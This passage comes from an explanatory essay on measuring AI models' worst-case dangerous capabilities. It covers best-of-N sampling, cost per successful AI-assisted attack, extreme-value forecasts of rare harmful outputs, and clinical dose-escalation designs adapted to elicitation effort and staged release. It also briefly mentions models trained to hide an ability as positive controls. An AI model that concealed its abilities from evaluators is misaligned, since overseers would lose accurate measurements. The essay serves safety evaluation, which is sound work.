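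Taking the worst of 10,000 answers also magnifies the effect of a grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if every answer were harmless. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%, since the same grader flagged answers from a third model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 17.9% of the questions.

### What a success costs

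Whether 10,000 attempts are realistic depends partly on their price. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one challenge, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run. An attacker would need 1/0.017, or about 59, runs on average, so the expected cost is $224. A second challenge had a success rate of 4.16% and cost $40.18 per run, so its expected cost is $965, and many criminals could afford either amount.

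An attacker with $224 can pay for 59 runs, which have only a 64% chance of including a success. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs 175 runs, which cost $667. The estimate is imprecise when there are few successes. If the 1.7% success rate came from one success in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the expected cost would be $43 to about $9,000.

If every attempt fails, evaluators can't calculate the expected cost of a success, but the rule of three gives a lower limit of about a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 on a large number of failed runs can be 95% confident that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average with that method. If the evaluator spent $2 in the same way, the limit would be only about 70 cents. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up.

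If running a model becomes 100 times cheaper, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. Many more people can then afford enough runs for the attack, even though the model's abilities and its success rate per run haven't changed.

### When an attacker can recognize a success and retry

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts works, but this helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

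Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has succeeded, but finding out whether a laboratory procedure has succeeded might take weeks of work and expensive materials. If checking each attempt in Irregular's first example cost $1,000, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $59,000 ($1,003.81/0.017).

The attacker also has to be free to try again. Irregular considers its measure most useful for attackers who can choose among many targets, who lose little when an attempt fails, and whose failures are hard to trace. It is less useful when one failed attempt could alert the defenders or set off a political crisis. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign. With a success rate of 1.7%, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

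0.017 / (0.017 + 0.983 × 0.1) = 15%,

however much money the attacker has. In that situation the success rate of the first few attempts matters more than their price.

### How maxima behave

The calculations so far assume that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. But attackers can also try different prompts, and some work much better than others. A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts wants to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send.

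Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the largest result likely to come from many attempts. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from only 50 years of records. It is similar to the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements tend toward a bell curve for most starting distributions, except that it applies to maxima, which tend toward one of a small number of other curves.

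The simplest case is a quantity whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). One measurement in n exceeds ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 measurements and 9.2 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in n raises this level by 2.3. The chance that all n measurements fall below ln n + z is

(1 − e^(−z)/n)^n,

which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution. The maximum keeps rising with n, but its scatter around ln n hardly changes.

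By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if suitably rescaled maxima approach a fixed distribution as the number of attempts grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers exponential tails and the normal distribution. The Fréchet family covers heavier tails. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², making ten times as many attempts multiplies the typical maximum by about three. The Weibull family covers quantities with a fixed upper limit.

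Typical measurements provide little information about which family applies or how fast the tail falls. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators use only the observations relevant to the extremes, which are a small part of the sample. A test of 1,000 prompts might supply ten useful observations.

### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

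*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this theory to prompts. It begins with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the behavior in question. This probability distinguishes a prompt that would work once in 100 tries from one that would work once in a billion, even though both may fail when an evaluator tries them once.

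The next step is to convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score has no upper limit, even though probabilities cannot exceed 1. A probability of 0.01% becomes a score of −2.22, 0.1% becomes −1.93, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line for large ψ:

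ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Finally, they extend the line. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The paper prints this formula with a sign error, using ln n − b instead of ln n + b. Converting the score back to a probability gives a forecast of exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

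Suppose that in a test of about 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line through those two points has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51, so Q(n) = −(11.51 − 22.38)/(−8.00) = −1.36, and the forecast probability is 2.1%.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
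| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 11.2% |

The printed formula would give a forecast of 97.5% for 1,000 prompts, although the line went through 0.1% at that point. Jones and colleagues could not have achieved the accuracy they report with errors that large, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the text.

The same line also helps estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

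### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models, which lack the training that turns a model into an assistant.

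The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal model, which uses the mean and spread of all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

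The 34% of forecasts that were too low matter most for safety, because a developer who relies on one may release a model without enough protection. Underestimates are also far too common for the forecasts to serve as upper 95% confidence limits. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

Even a perfectly fitted line would not give an upper limit. By definition, one prompt in n exceeds Q(n), so the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, a developer would have to read the line at about 20 times the planned number of prompts. In the example with 100,000 prompts, this raises the estimate from 2.1% to about 7%. The developer would also need a margin for errors in the line itself, which is fitted to only ten points.

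### Tests on newer models

Later results are less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on eleven newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models.

In one case, Schwarzer and Niekum randomly divided 2,300 prompts into 250 for the forecast and 2,050 for checking it. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, though it extrapolated to a set only eight times as large. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but eight of the other 39 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

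They trace such failures to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the true scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low. With a lighter tail, the forecast is too high.

The second is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will produce the worst results. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, even if the evaluators sampled at random from the right population.

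Random error in the ten scores usually has the opposite effect, making the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. That may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. One AI model wrote all their prompts from one set of instructions, so the prompts probably included fewer unusual kinds than real users' prompts do.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that its worst results become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's ordinary behavior. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

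### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each prompt, and directly measuring a probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

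Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives once in ten tries and the original once in 10,000 gets a weight of 0.001. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

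In 2024, Google DeepMind tried a related approach for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In its "expert best-of-N" method, the agent proposes N next actions and software ranks them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and selects the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert selects the action in position i, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the estimated chance that the agent would finish the task alone.

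Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that these weights are wrong for importance sampling. A step's weight can never exceed 1/2, even if almost any action would work. An agent that gets each of ten easy steps right 99% of the time would finish the task about 90% of the time, but the method's estimate would be at most (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Adding a trivial eleventh step would halve that maximum.

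In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the method underestimated success on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. Højmark and colleagues judged it unreliable for safety decisions. It would have especially misled a developer looking for an upper bound, because it could make a capable agent appear almost harmless.

Højmark and colleagues also found a bias in Google DeepMind's milestone method, which divides a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage in turn, and multiplies the success rates. This works if the agent has to complete the stages in a fixed order. When they judged agents only by their final answers, the method's estimates were consistently too low because the agents had found routes that the milestones didn't allow for. For seven of ten tasks, the method's 97.5% interval did not include the true rate.

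*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how much an upper bound can depend on the assumption that an agent must pass every milestone to finish a task. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, two models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and the reported upper bound on the probability of finishing the task was below one in 2,700. If each model had instead failed 40 runs of the complete task, the one-sided 97.5% confidence limit would have been 8.8%, more than 200 times as high. The two bounds are defined differently, but most of the gap comes from the assumption about milestones.

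### More attempts and new methods

All these forecasts describe further draws from a process that evaluators have already sampled. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from earlier failures. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

A small change can break the assumption. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question, rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Evaluators can include rewordings in their sample, but only the kinds they think of.

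Changing the computing budget causes a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Pass@k can't predict these changes from shorter runs, because ten 100-step runs each start from nothing, while one 1,000-step run can build on what the agent has already found.

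A forecast that treats elicitation methods as random draws can be far too low when a new method differs in kind from the earlier ones. In the earlier example with ten methods, the first nine had success rates between 0% and 2%, with an average of 1%. If rates followed an exponential distribution with that average, the chance that the next method would reach 40% would be e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion. The tenth method did reach 40%, but it was a different kind of method, software that let the model test and revise its attack. The developer could learn how well it worked only by building it, perhaps as one of a series of planned increases in effort.

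## Dose-escalation designs applied to elicitation and release

In a phase 1 cancer trial, researchers raise the dose in planned steps, with a rule for when to stop, to find the maximum tolerated dose. They start a few patients on a very cautious dose, usually based on animal studies, and check for serious side effects before giving the next patients more. Evaluators who raise elicitation effort in steps and developers who release a model to more users in steps make similar decisions, so both might be able to use these rules.

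### The 3+3 rule

The most common rule is the 3+3 design. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 and found that about 74% of those that escalated doses used it. Three patients take a dose, and what happens next depends on how many have a serious side effect:

- If none does, the next three patients take the next higher dose.
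- If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
- If two or more do, out of three or six patients, the trial stops. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose a dose causes serious side effects in 30% of patients. The trial moves past it if the first three patients are all unharmed, or if one of them is harmed and the next three are not:

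0.7³ + (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) × 0.7³ = 0.343 + 0.151 = 49%

In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) give the general formula as q³ + 3pq⁵, where p is the rate of serious side effects and q is 1 − p.

| True rate of serious side effects | Chance that the trial moves past the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
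| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

If doctors accept a 30% rate, the rule makes mistakes in both directions. It moves past a dose with a 40% rate almost a third of the time, and it stops at a dose with an acceptable 20% rate 29% of the time. The rule also has no setting for the rate doctors accept, and in practice it targets about 20%.

### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 rule uses only results from patients on the current dose, while the continual reassessment method uses results from every dose to estimate a curve relating dose to risk. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) explains how to set up a trial that uses this method. Before the trial, doctors choose a target rate of serious side effects and guess the actual rate at each dose. In one common version of the model, the true rate at each dose is the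 guess raised to a power a, which is the same for all doses. The drug is more toxic than the doctors thought if a is below 1 and less toxic if a is above 1.

Suppose the target is 25% and the guesses for four doses are 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. Three patients take dose 1 without harm. Three take dose 2, and one has a serious side effect. The value of a that makes these results most likely is 0.75, which raises the estimates for all four doses, including the two that nobody has taken. Dose 2 is now closest to the target, so three more patients take it. If none of them is harmed, a rises to 0.96 and dose 3 becomes the closest.

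| Dose | Doctors' guess | Estimate after 6 patients | Estimate after 9 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 50.1% | 41.4% |

A more cautious version picks the dose closest to the target without exceeding it, and would stay at dose 2. Estimating a this way requires at least one patient with a serious side effect and one without. Researchers who want to use the model from the start can put a prior distribution on a instead.

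### The BOIN design

BOIN, short for Bayesian optimal interval, gets similar accuracy without a curve. Researchers compare the observed rate at the current dose with two limits that they calculate before the trial. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the formulas. For a 30% target, the usual settings treat 18% as clearly too low and 42% as clearly too high, which gives

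lower limit = ln(0.82/0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236

upper limit = ln(0.70/0.58) / ln[(0.42 × 0.70)/(0.30 × 0.58)] = 0.358

An observed rate of 0.236 is equally likely under true rates of 18% and 30%, and one of 0.358 is equally likely under 30% and 42%. The trial moves up a dose if the observed rate is at or below the lower limit, moves down if it is above the upper limit, and otherwise stays. Kojima (2022), in *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial*, converts the limits into counts that a doctor can look up:

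| Patients treated at the dose | Move up if this many or fewer are harmed | Move down if this many or more are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |

A safety rule removes a dose and all higher doses once there is more than a 95% probability that the dose's true rate of harm exceeds the target. Harm to three out of three patients, or four out of six, is enough to trigger the rule.

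In *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated trials of up to 30 patients with a target toxicity rate of 30%. The 3+3 rule picked the right dose 35% of the time, the continual reassessment method 60% and BOIN 61%, though the 3+3 rule gave fewer patients too high a dose. Even the two better methods picked the wrong dose in about 40% of trials, because 30 patients spread over five doses is a small sample.

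### When the highest tolerated dose is not the best

In Li, Zhou and Yan's review, 48% of dose-escalation trials never reached a maximum tolerated dose, the limit they were designed to find. The review's abstract gives the figure as over 50%.

One reason is that cancer drugs have changed. Older chemotherapies tend to become both more effective and more toxic as the dose rises, so the highest tolerable dose was a reasonable choice. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular pathway. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that lower doses of these drugs may work as well with fewer side effects, and that the maximum tolerated dose "may never be reached". The agency now recommends that companies compare several doses, preferably in a randomized trial, before applying for approval. This guidance grew out of the FDA's *Project Optimus*,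 which aims to change how companies choose cancer drug doses.

Practice has been slow to follow. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, 2026) describes the case of the lung cancer drug sotorasib. Doses above 240 mg a day did not raise the amount of drug in patients' blood but caused more side effects, especially diarrhea. The FDA required the manufacturer, Amgen, to compare 240 mg with the approved dose of 960 mg. The comparison did not show that 960 mg was better on the agency's chosen measure, but it remained the approved dose.

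### Treating elicitation effort as the dose

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that uses 3+3, continual reassessment or BOIN to test or release an AI model. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well AI models choose designs for phase 1 trials. The applications to AI in this section are therefore hypothetical, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

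In the first construction, the dose is elicitation effort and the side effect is success at a dangerous task. The goal is to find the largest effort at which the success rate stays at or below a chosen limit. If attackers can apply more effort than that, the developer needs safeguards.

Suppose evaluators use BOIN with a 30% limit and four levels of effort, from $100 to $100,000 per campaign. In each campaign, one team tries to break into a practice computer system with the model's help, without sharing information with other teams. The evaluators plan 24 campaigns, in groups of three.

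All three campaigns at $100 and all three at $1,000 fail. At $10,000, one of three succeeds, so the evaluators stay at that level. The next three fail, making one success in six, so they move up to $100,000. Two of three succeed there, and they return to $10,000. Three more campaigns at that level produce one success, making two in nine, or 22%, so they move up again. Three more campaigns at $100,000 produce two successes, making four in six, which is enough to remove that level. The last three campaigns, at $10,000, produce one success.

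| Budget per campaign | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| $1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| $10,000 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 67% |

The design selects a spending limit of $10,000. If the threat scenario involves a gang with $100,000 to spend, the model needs safeguards. Amateurs with $1,000 are below the limit, but three failed campaigns at that budget are weak evidence, because the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate is 63%.

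Cancer researchers address this by backfilling, or adding patients at lower doses while the trial continues. *BE-BOIN* (2026) builds backfilling into a version of BOIN. The evaluators could likewise run another 26 campaigns at $1,000 each, for a total of $26,000, which is less than three campaigns at $10,000 each. If all 26 failed, the upper limit would fall below 10%.

### Whether success rises with effort

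Dose-escalation designs assume that the risk never falls as the dose rises. The best success rate an attacker can achieve also never falls as the budget grows, because the attacker can leave money unspent. The measured rate can still fall if evaluators spend the extra money badly. In the example, an attacker with $100,000 could run ten $10,000 campaigns instead of one large one. If each independently has a 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 94%, above the 67% that evaluators measured. Each level should therefore be a total budget that the team can divide as it likes.

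Measurements on real AI models don't always rise steadily. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) treats the number of extra fine-tuning examples as a dose. One version of the model gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time at first, 26.2% after 500 more examples and 21.7% after 1,000. The final drop could easily be chance, but the earlier rise is harder to attribute to chance. That rise would be a problem for a smooth curve like the one used in the continual reassessment method if the doctors, or the evaluators, had expected small steps when they made their guesses.

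New methods can cause even larger jumps, as the purpose-built software did in the example with ten elicitation methods. BOIN handles jumps better than a fitted curve does, because it doesn't predict results at levels that evaluators haven't tried.

Elicitation effort also has several dimensions, and nobody can tell in advance whether $10,000 of computing time will achieve more than $10,000 of fine-tuning. Researchers have the same difficulty when they raise the doses of two drugs together. A version of BOIN for drug combinations looks for a boundary of several dose pairs instead of a single maximum. Evaluators could map a similar boundary for computing time and fine-tuning, but they would have to run many more campaigns.

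### Independence and delay

The designs treat patients as independent, so the teams in the example share nothing. But an elicitation team normally improves by building on what worked at a lower budget. Evaluators who start every campaign afresh may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could do. If they carry lessons forward, the success rate may rise with experience as well as budget, and $10,000 campaigns late in the test would then not be comparable with early ones.

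Delayed results are a smaller problem in AI testing. In a drug trial, some side effects appear only after weeks or months, and the basic BOIN design makes new patients wait until everyone on the current dose has finished the observation period. An extension called TITE-BOIN gives patients still under observation partial credit for the time they have completed. In Kojima's example, two patients who have gone one month and two months without harm, out of a three-month period, together count as one unharmed patient. The result of a hacking campaign is usually known as soon as it ends, though a campaign that involves laboratory work might take weeks.

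However, the result can go out of date because the same campaign costs less as computing gets cheaper, whereas a drug's maximum tolerated dose doesn't fall when the drug gets cheaper.

### The tolerated rate

According to Wheeler and colleagues, cancer researchers often set the target toxicity rate between 20% and 35%, and some have gone as high as 40%. Patients with few other options may accept such risks. A developer could also accept a 30% success rate on a practice system if the practice task were much easier than a real attack, but a 30% chance of success per campaign would be far too high if the task were close to a real attack.

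The designs do not work well with a much lower target unless the groups are much larger. With a 1% target and the usual settings, BOIN moves up if the observed success rate is at or below 0.78% and down if it is at or above 1.19%. The evaluators would therefore move up after three failed campaigns, which would happen 73% of the time at a level where the true success rate was 10%, ten times the target. After a single success, they would have to move down unless they had run at least 85 campaigns at that level, and they would need at least 128 before they could move up.

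Evaluators could instead require 299 failed campaigns at each level, the number needed to bring the upper confidence limit below 1%. At $10,000 per campaign, each level would cost about $3 million. Nearly all the assurance would then come from the number of campaigns rather than the escalation rule.

### Why evaluators can start at the top

Phase 1 researchers start at low doses and stop early to protect patients. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* describes the continual reassessment method as a way to treat as few patients as possible at doses that are too high or too low. But nobody is hurt when a model breaks into a practice system, so evaluators have no ethical reason to avoid high effort. They are looking for successes, and they want to continue past the point where a trial would stop because they can't infer from a result of 67% at $100,000 what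 the result would be at $1 million.

They could therefore begin with the largest budget. If all 24 campaigns at $100,000 failed, the upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 12%. That limit would also apply to every smaller budget, provided the success rate never falls as the budget rises. In the example, they would need only a few campaigns to discover that the model was dangerous at the largest budget.

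The main argument for starting low is cost. The 24 campaigns in the example cost about $720,000, while 24 at the top level would cost $2.4 million. Starting low also shows roughly where the danger begins, which a developer needs to know if it wants to treat amateurs and well-funded gangs as separate threats. Some tasks are also dangerous in themselves. If success means producing a working pathogen, the evaluators have the same reason to stop as investigators in a drug trial.

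As in the trials that never reached a maximum tolerated dose, if no budget up to $100,000 pushes the success rate above the limit, the evaluators do not know what budget would, if any. This matters less for a drug, because a doctor can prescribe no more than the highest dose tested, whereas an attacker can spend more than the evaluators did. A plateau would be more reassuring. Sotorasib's blood levels did not keep rising at doses above 240 mg, and if a model's success rate stopped rising at budgets above $10,000, attackers who spent more on the same methods would probably gain little.

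### Treating access as the dose

In the second construction, the dose is the number of people who can use a model, and the side effect is an incident of someone using it to cause harm. Software companies already release products in stages. For example, Apple's App Store lets developers spread an update over seven days. Makers of health AI do something similar, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists clinical pilots and staged rollouts among the steps before broad deployment.

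Suppose a developer plans to release a model to 1,000 people, then 10,000, 100,000 and a million. At every stage, each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident in any month. Unlike a higher drug dose, which changes the risk to each patient, a larger release changes only the number of users. To apply the 3+3 rule, the developer therefore has to count the whole public, observed for one month, as one "patient", and spends three to six months at each stage.

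| People with access | Chance of an incident in a month | Chance of moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | not applicable |

The rule selects 10,000 people 86% of the time. This is sensible if the developer can tolerate roughly a 20% chance of an incident each month, but a developer that hoped to serve millions would probably reject the rule rather than accept that number.

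A release stage with no incidents provides limited evidence about the next, larger stage. Three months with 10,000 users and no incidents amount to 30,000 user-months, so by the rule of three the 95% upper limit on the risk is 1 in 10,000 per user per month. A risk at that limit would produce an average of 10 incidents a month among 100,000 users and 100 among a million. Each stage is a better test of the next when the increase in users is smaller.

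### A budget for harm

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a method for staged releases of technology products in general, and does not mention dangerous AI models. The company sets a budget for the total harm it will accept over the whole release, and a small probability, such as 5%, of exceeding it. Harm is the treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), summed over everyone who receives the new version instead of averaged. With four stages and equal shares, each stage gets a probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3%. At each stage, an algorithm estimates the remaining budget and chooses the largest number of users that keeps the chance of exhausting it below 1.3%. If the budget is gone, nobody else gets the new version.

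Setting a budget for adverse effects has an advantage over the 3+3 rule, which doesn't count harm at earlier doses once the trial has moved on. Li, Mao and Bojinov know of no clinical trial method that sets such a budget.

The main version of the algorithm assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve and updates on their average and spread. That works for a fault that slightly annoys many users. If instead one user in 100,000 causes $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 per user, but a first stage with 1,000 users has a 99% chance of showing no damage. Unless the company's prior allows for such rare, large losses, the algorithm will speed up the release after that clean result.

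### Checking the assumptions for staged release

The expected number of incidents usually rises with the number of users, so the monotonicity assumption is plausible. It can fail if early users include defenders, such as software maintainers who use the model to fix flaws before everyone else gets it. The general release may then cause fewer incidents than it would have without those fixes.

The type of user can matter more than the number. Li, Mao and Bojinov describe phased releases in which companies usually pick early users at random, so that the results apply to later users. A developer worried about misuse would prefer to start with people it has vetted. That lowers the risk in the first stages, but finding no misuse among 10,000 vetted professionals is poor evidence about 10,000 members of the public, a few of whom may be criminals. A developer could add a small random sample of ordinary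 applicants to each early stage, though this would add some risk.

Independence is harder to defend here than in the first construction. Li, Mao and Bojinov assume that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has access. But if one user finds a way around the safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day. Successive months are not independent either, because an attack that worked in March will probably still work in April.

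The delay between access and harm is also longer than in a dose-escalation trial. An attacker might get access in the first month and act in the seventh, by which time the developer could have moved up two stages. TITE-BOIN's partial credit would be misleading here because it treats every month without an incident as equally informative, and the months an attacker spends preparing would pass without incident whether or not an attack followed. The developer would also need to learn of the incident and trace it to the model, as it would after full release.

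The rates of harm tolerated in cancer trials are not acceptable for serious harm. A rule that reduces access after the first catastrophe acts too late, and developers cannot reduce access once users have downloaded the model's weights. The developer can instead count less serious events that tend to come first, such as blocked attempts at a dangerous task or small frauds. A version of BOIN for several kinds of side effect gives each kind its own target. The trial moves to a higher dose only if the rate of every kind is at or below its lower limit, and to a lower dose if any rate is above its upper limit. A developer could set a target of 30% a month for minor incidents and a much lower target for serious incidents, although the lower target would need far more data.

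Someone also has to choose those targets. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgment. They write that under the EU's AI Act, the moral part should reflect what society finds acceptable and should not be left to a company's safety engineers or managers alone. Unlike patients in a cancer trial, the people who bear a model's risk may not have agreed to it.

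The reason for stopping does carry over to staged release. Pausing at 10,000 users protects the public, just as stopping a trial protects the next patients, but it also withholds the model from people who would benefit. As in the FDA's newer approach to dosing, the widest release the public can tolerate may not be the best one, if a smaller release to hospitals and software maintainers would deliver most of the benefit with fewer incidents. A developer could compare the two by randomly choosing which regions get wide access first, but only for incidents that mostly stay within the region where they start, which cyberattacks usually don't.

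## Medical studies that seek the extreme, and the use of positive controls

Researchers use phase 1 trials to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Drug companies also run studies in which volunteers take several times the normal dose, cover most of their skin with sunscreen, or take an opioid that chemists have tampered with. These studies are closer than phase 3 trials to dangerous-capability tests, although each still averages over something. Some include a positive control, a drug already known to have the effect, to show that the study could have detected it. AI researchers have also built positive controls, by training models to hide an ability.

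### The largest effect on the heartbeat

The QT interval, which doctors read from an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to fire and recharge electrically. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to a sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Several drugs have left the market for this reason. The rhythm is too rare to show up reliably in a small trial, so researchers measure the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, as an imperfect stand-in.

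The standard design, the "thorough QT study", comes from ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Researchers compare the new drug with a placebo and a positive control, usually in healthy volunteers. If it is safe, they give the new drug at "substantial multiples" of the highest exposure they expect in patients. They can also raise exposure by adding a second drug that makes the body remove the first more slowly.

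The researchers calculate the mean difference between the drug and the placebo at several times after the dose, and take the largest. The study is negative if the upper 95% confidence limit on the largest difference is below 10 milliseconds. Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less on average do not appear to cause the dangerous rhythm, and a limit below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the true mean effect is no more than about 5.

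Suppose the mean differences are 2, 6 and 4 milliseconds at one, two and four hours, each with a standard error of 2. The upper limit for the largest difference is 6 + 1.645 × 2 = 9.3 milliseconds, so the study is negative. With half as many volunteers, the standard error would be 2.8 and the limit 10.7, and the same drug would fail. As with an equivalence test, a company cannot get a reassuring result just by running a small study.

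The study tests an extreme dose and looks for the moment of greatest effect, but it averages across participants. Those participants are also at lower risk than many patients, because ICH suggests excluding anyone with heart failure or an already long QT interval. A mean change of 5 milliseconds could come from a change of 5 milliseconds in everyone, or from a change of 100 milliseconds in one person in 20 and no change in the rest. ICH therefore asks researchers to examine outliers too. After a positive study, the company has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials and include patients with additional risk factors. A positive result triggers closer study, much like the alert thresholds in AI developers' safety policies, but does not show that the drug causes the dangerous rhythm.

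### The most a label allows

Doctors once commonly believed that medicines applied to the skin did not enter the blood in significant amounts. Even after researchers recognized that they might, laboratory methods were not always sensitive enough to measure the amount absorbed. The FDA's *Maximal Usage Trials for Topically Applied Active Ingredients* (2019) explains how companies should now test for absorption.

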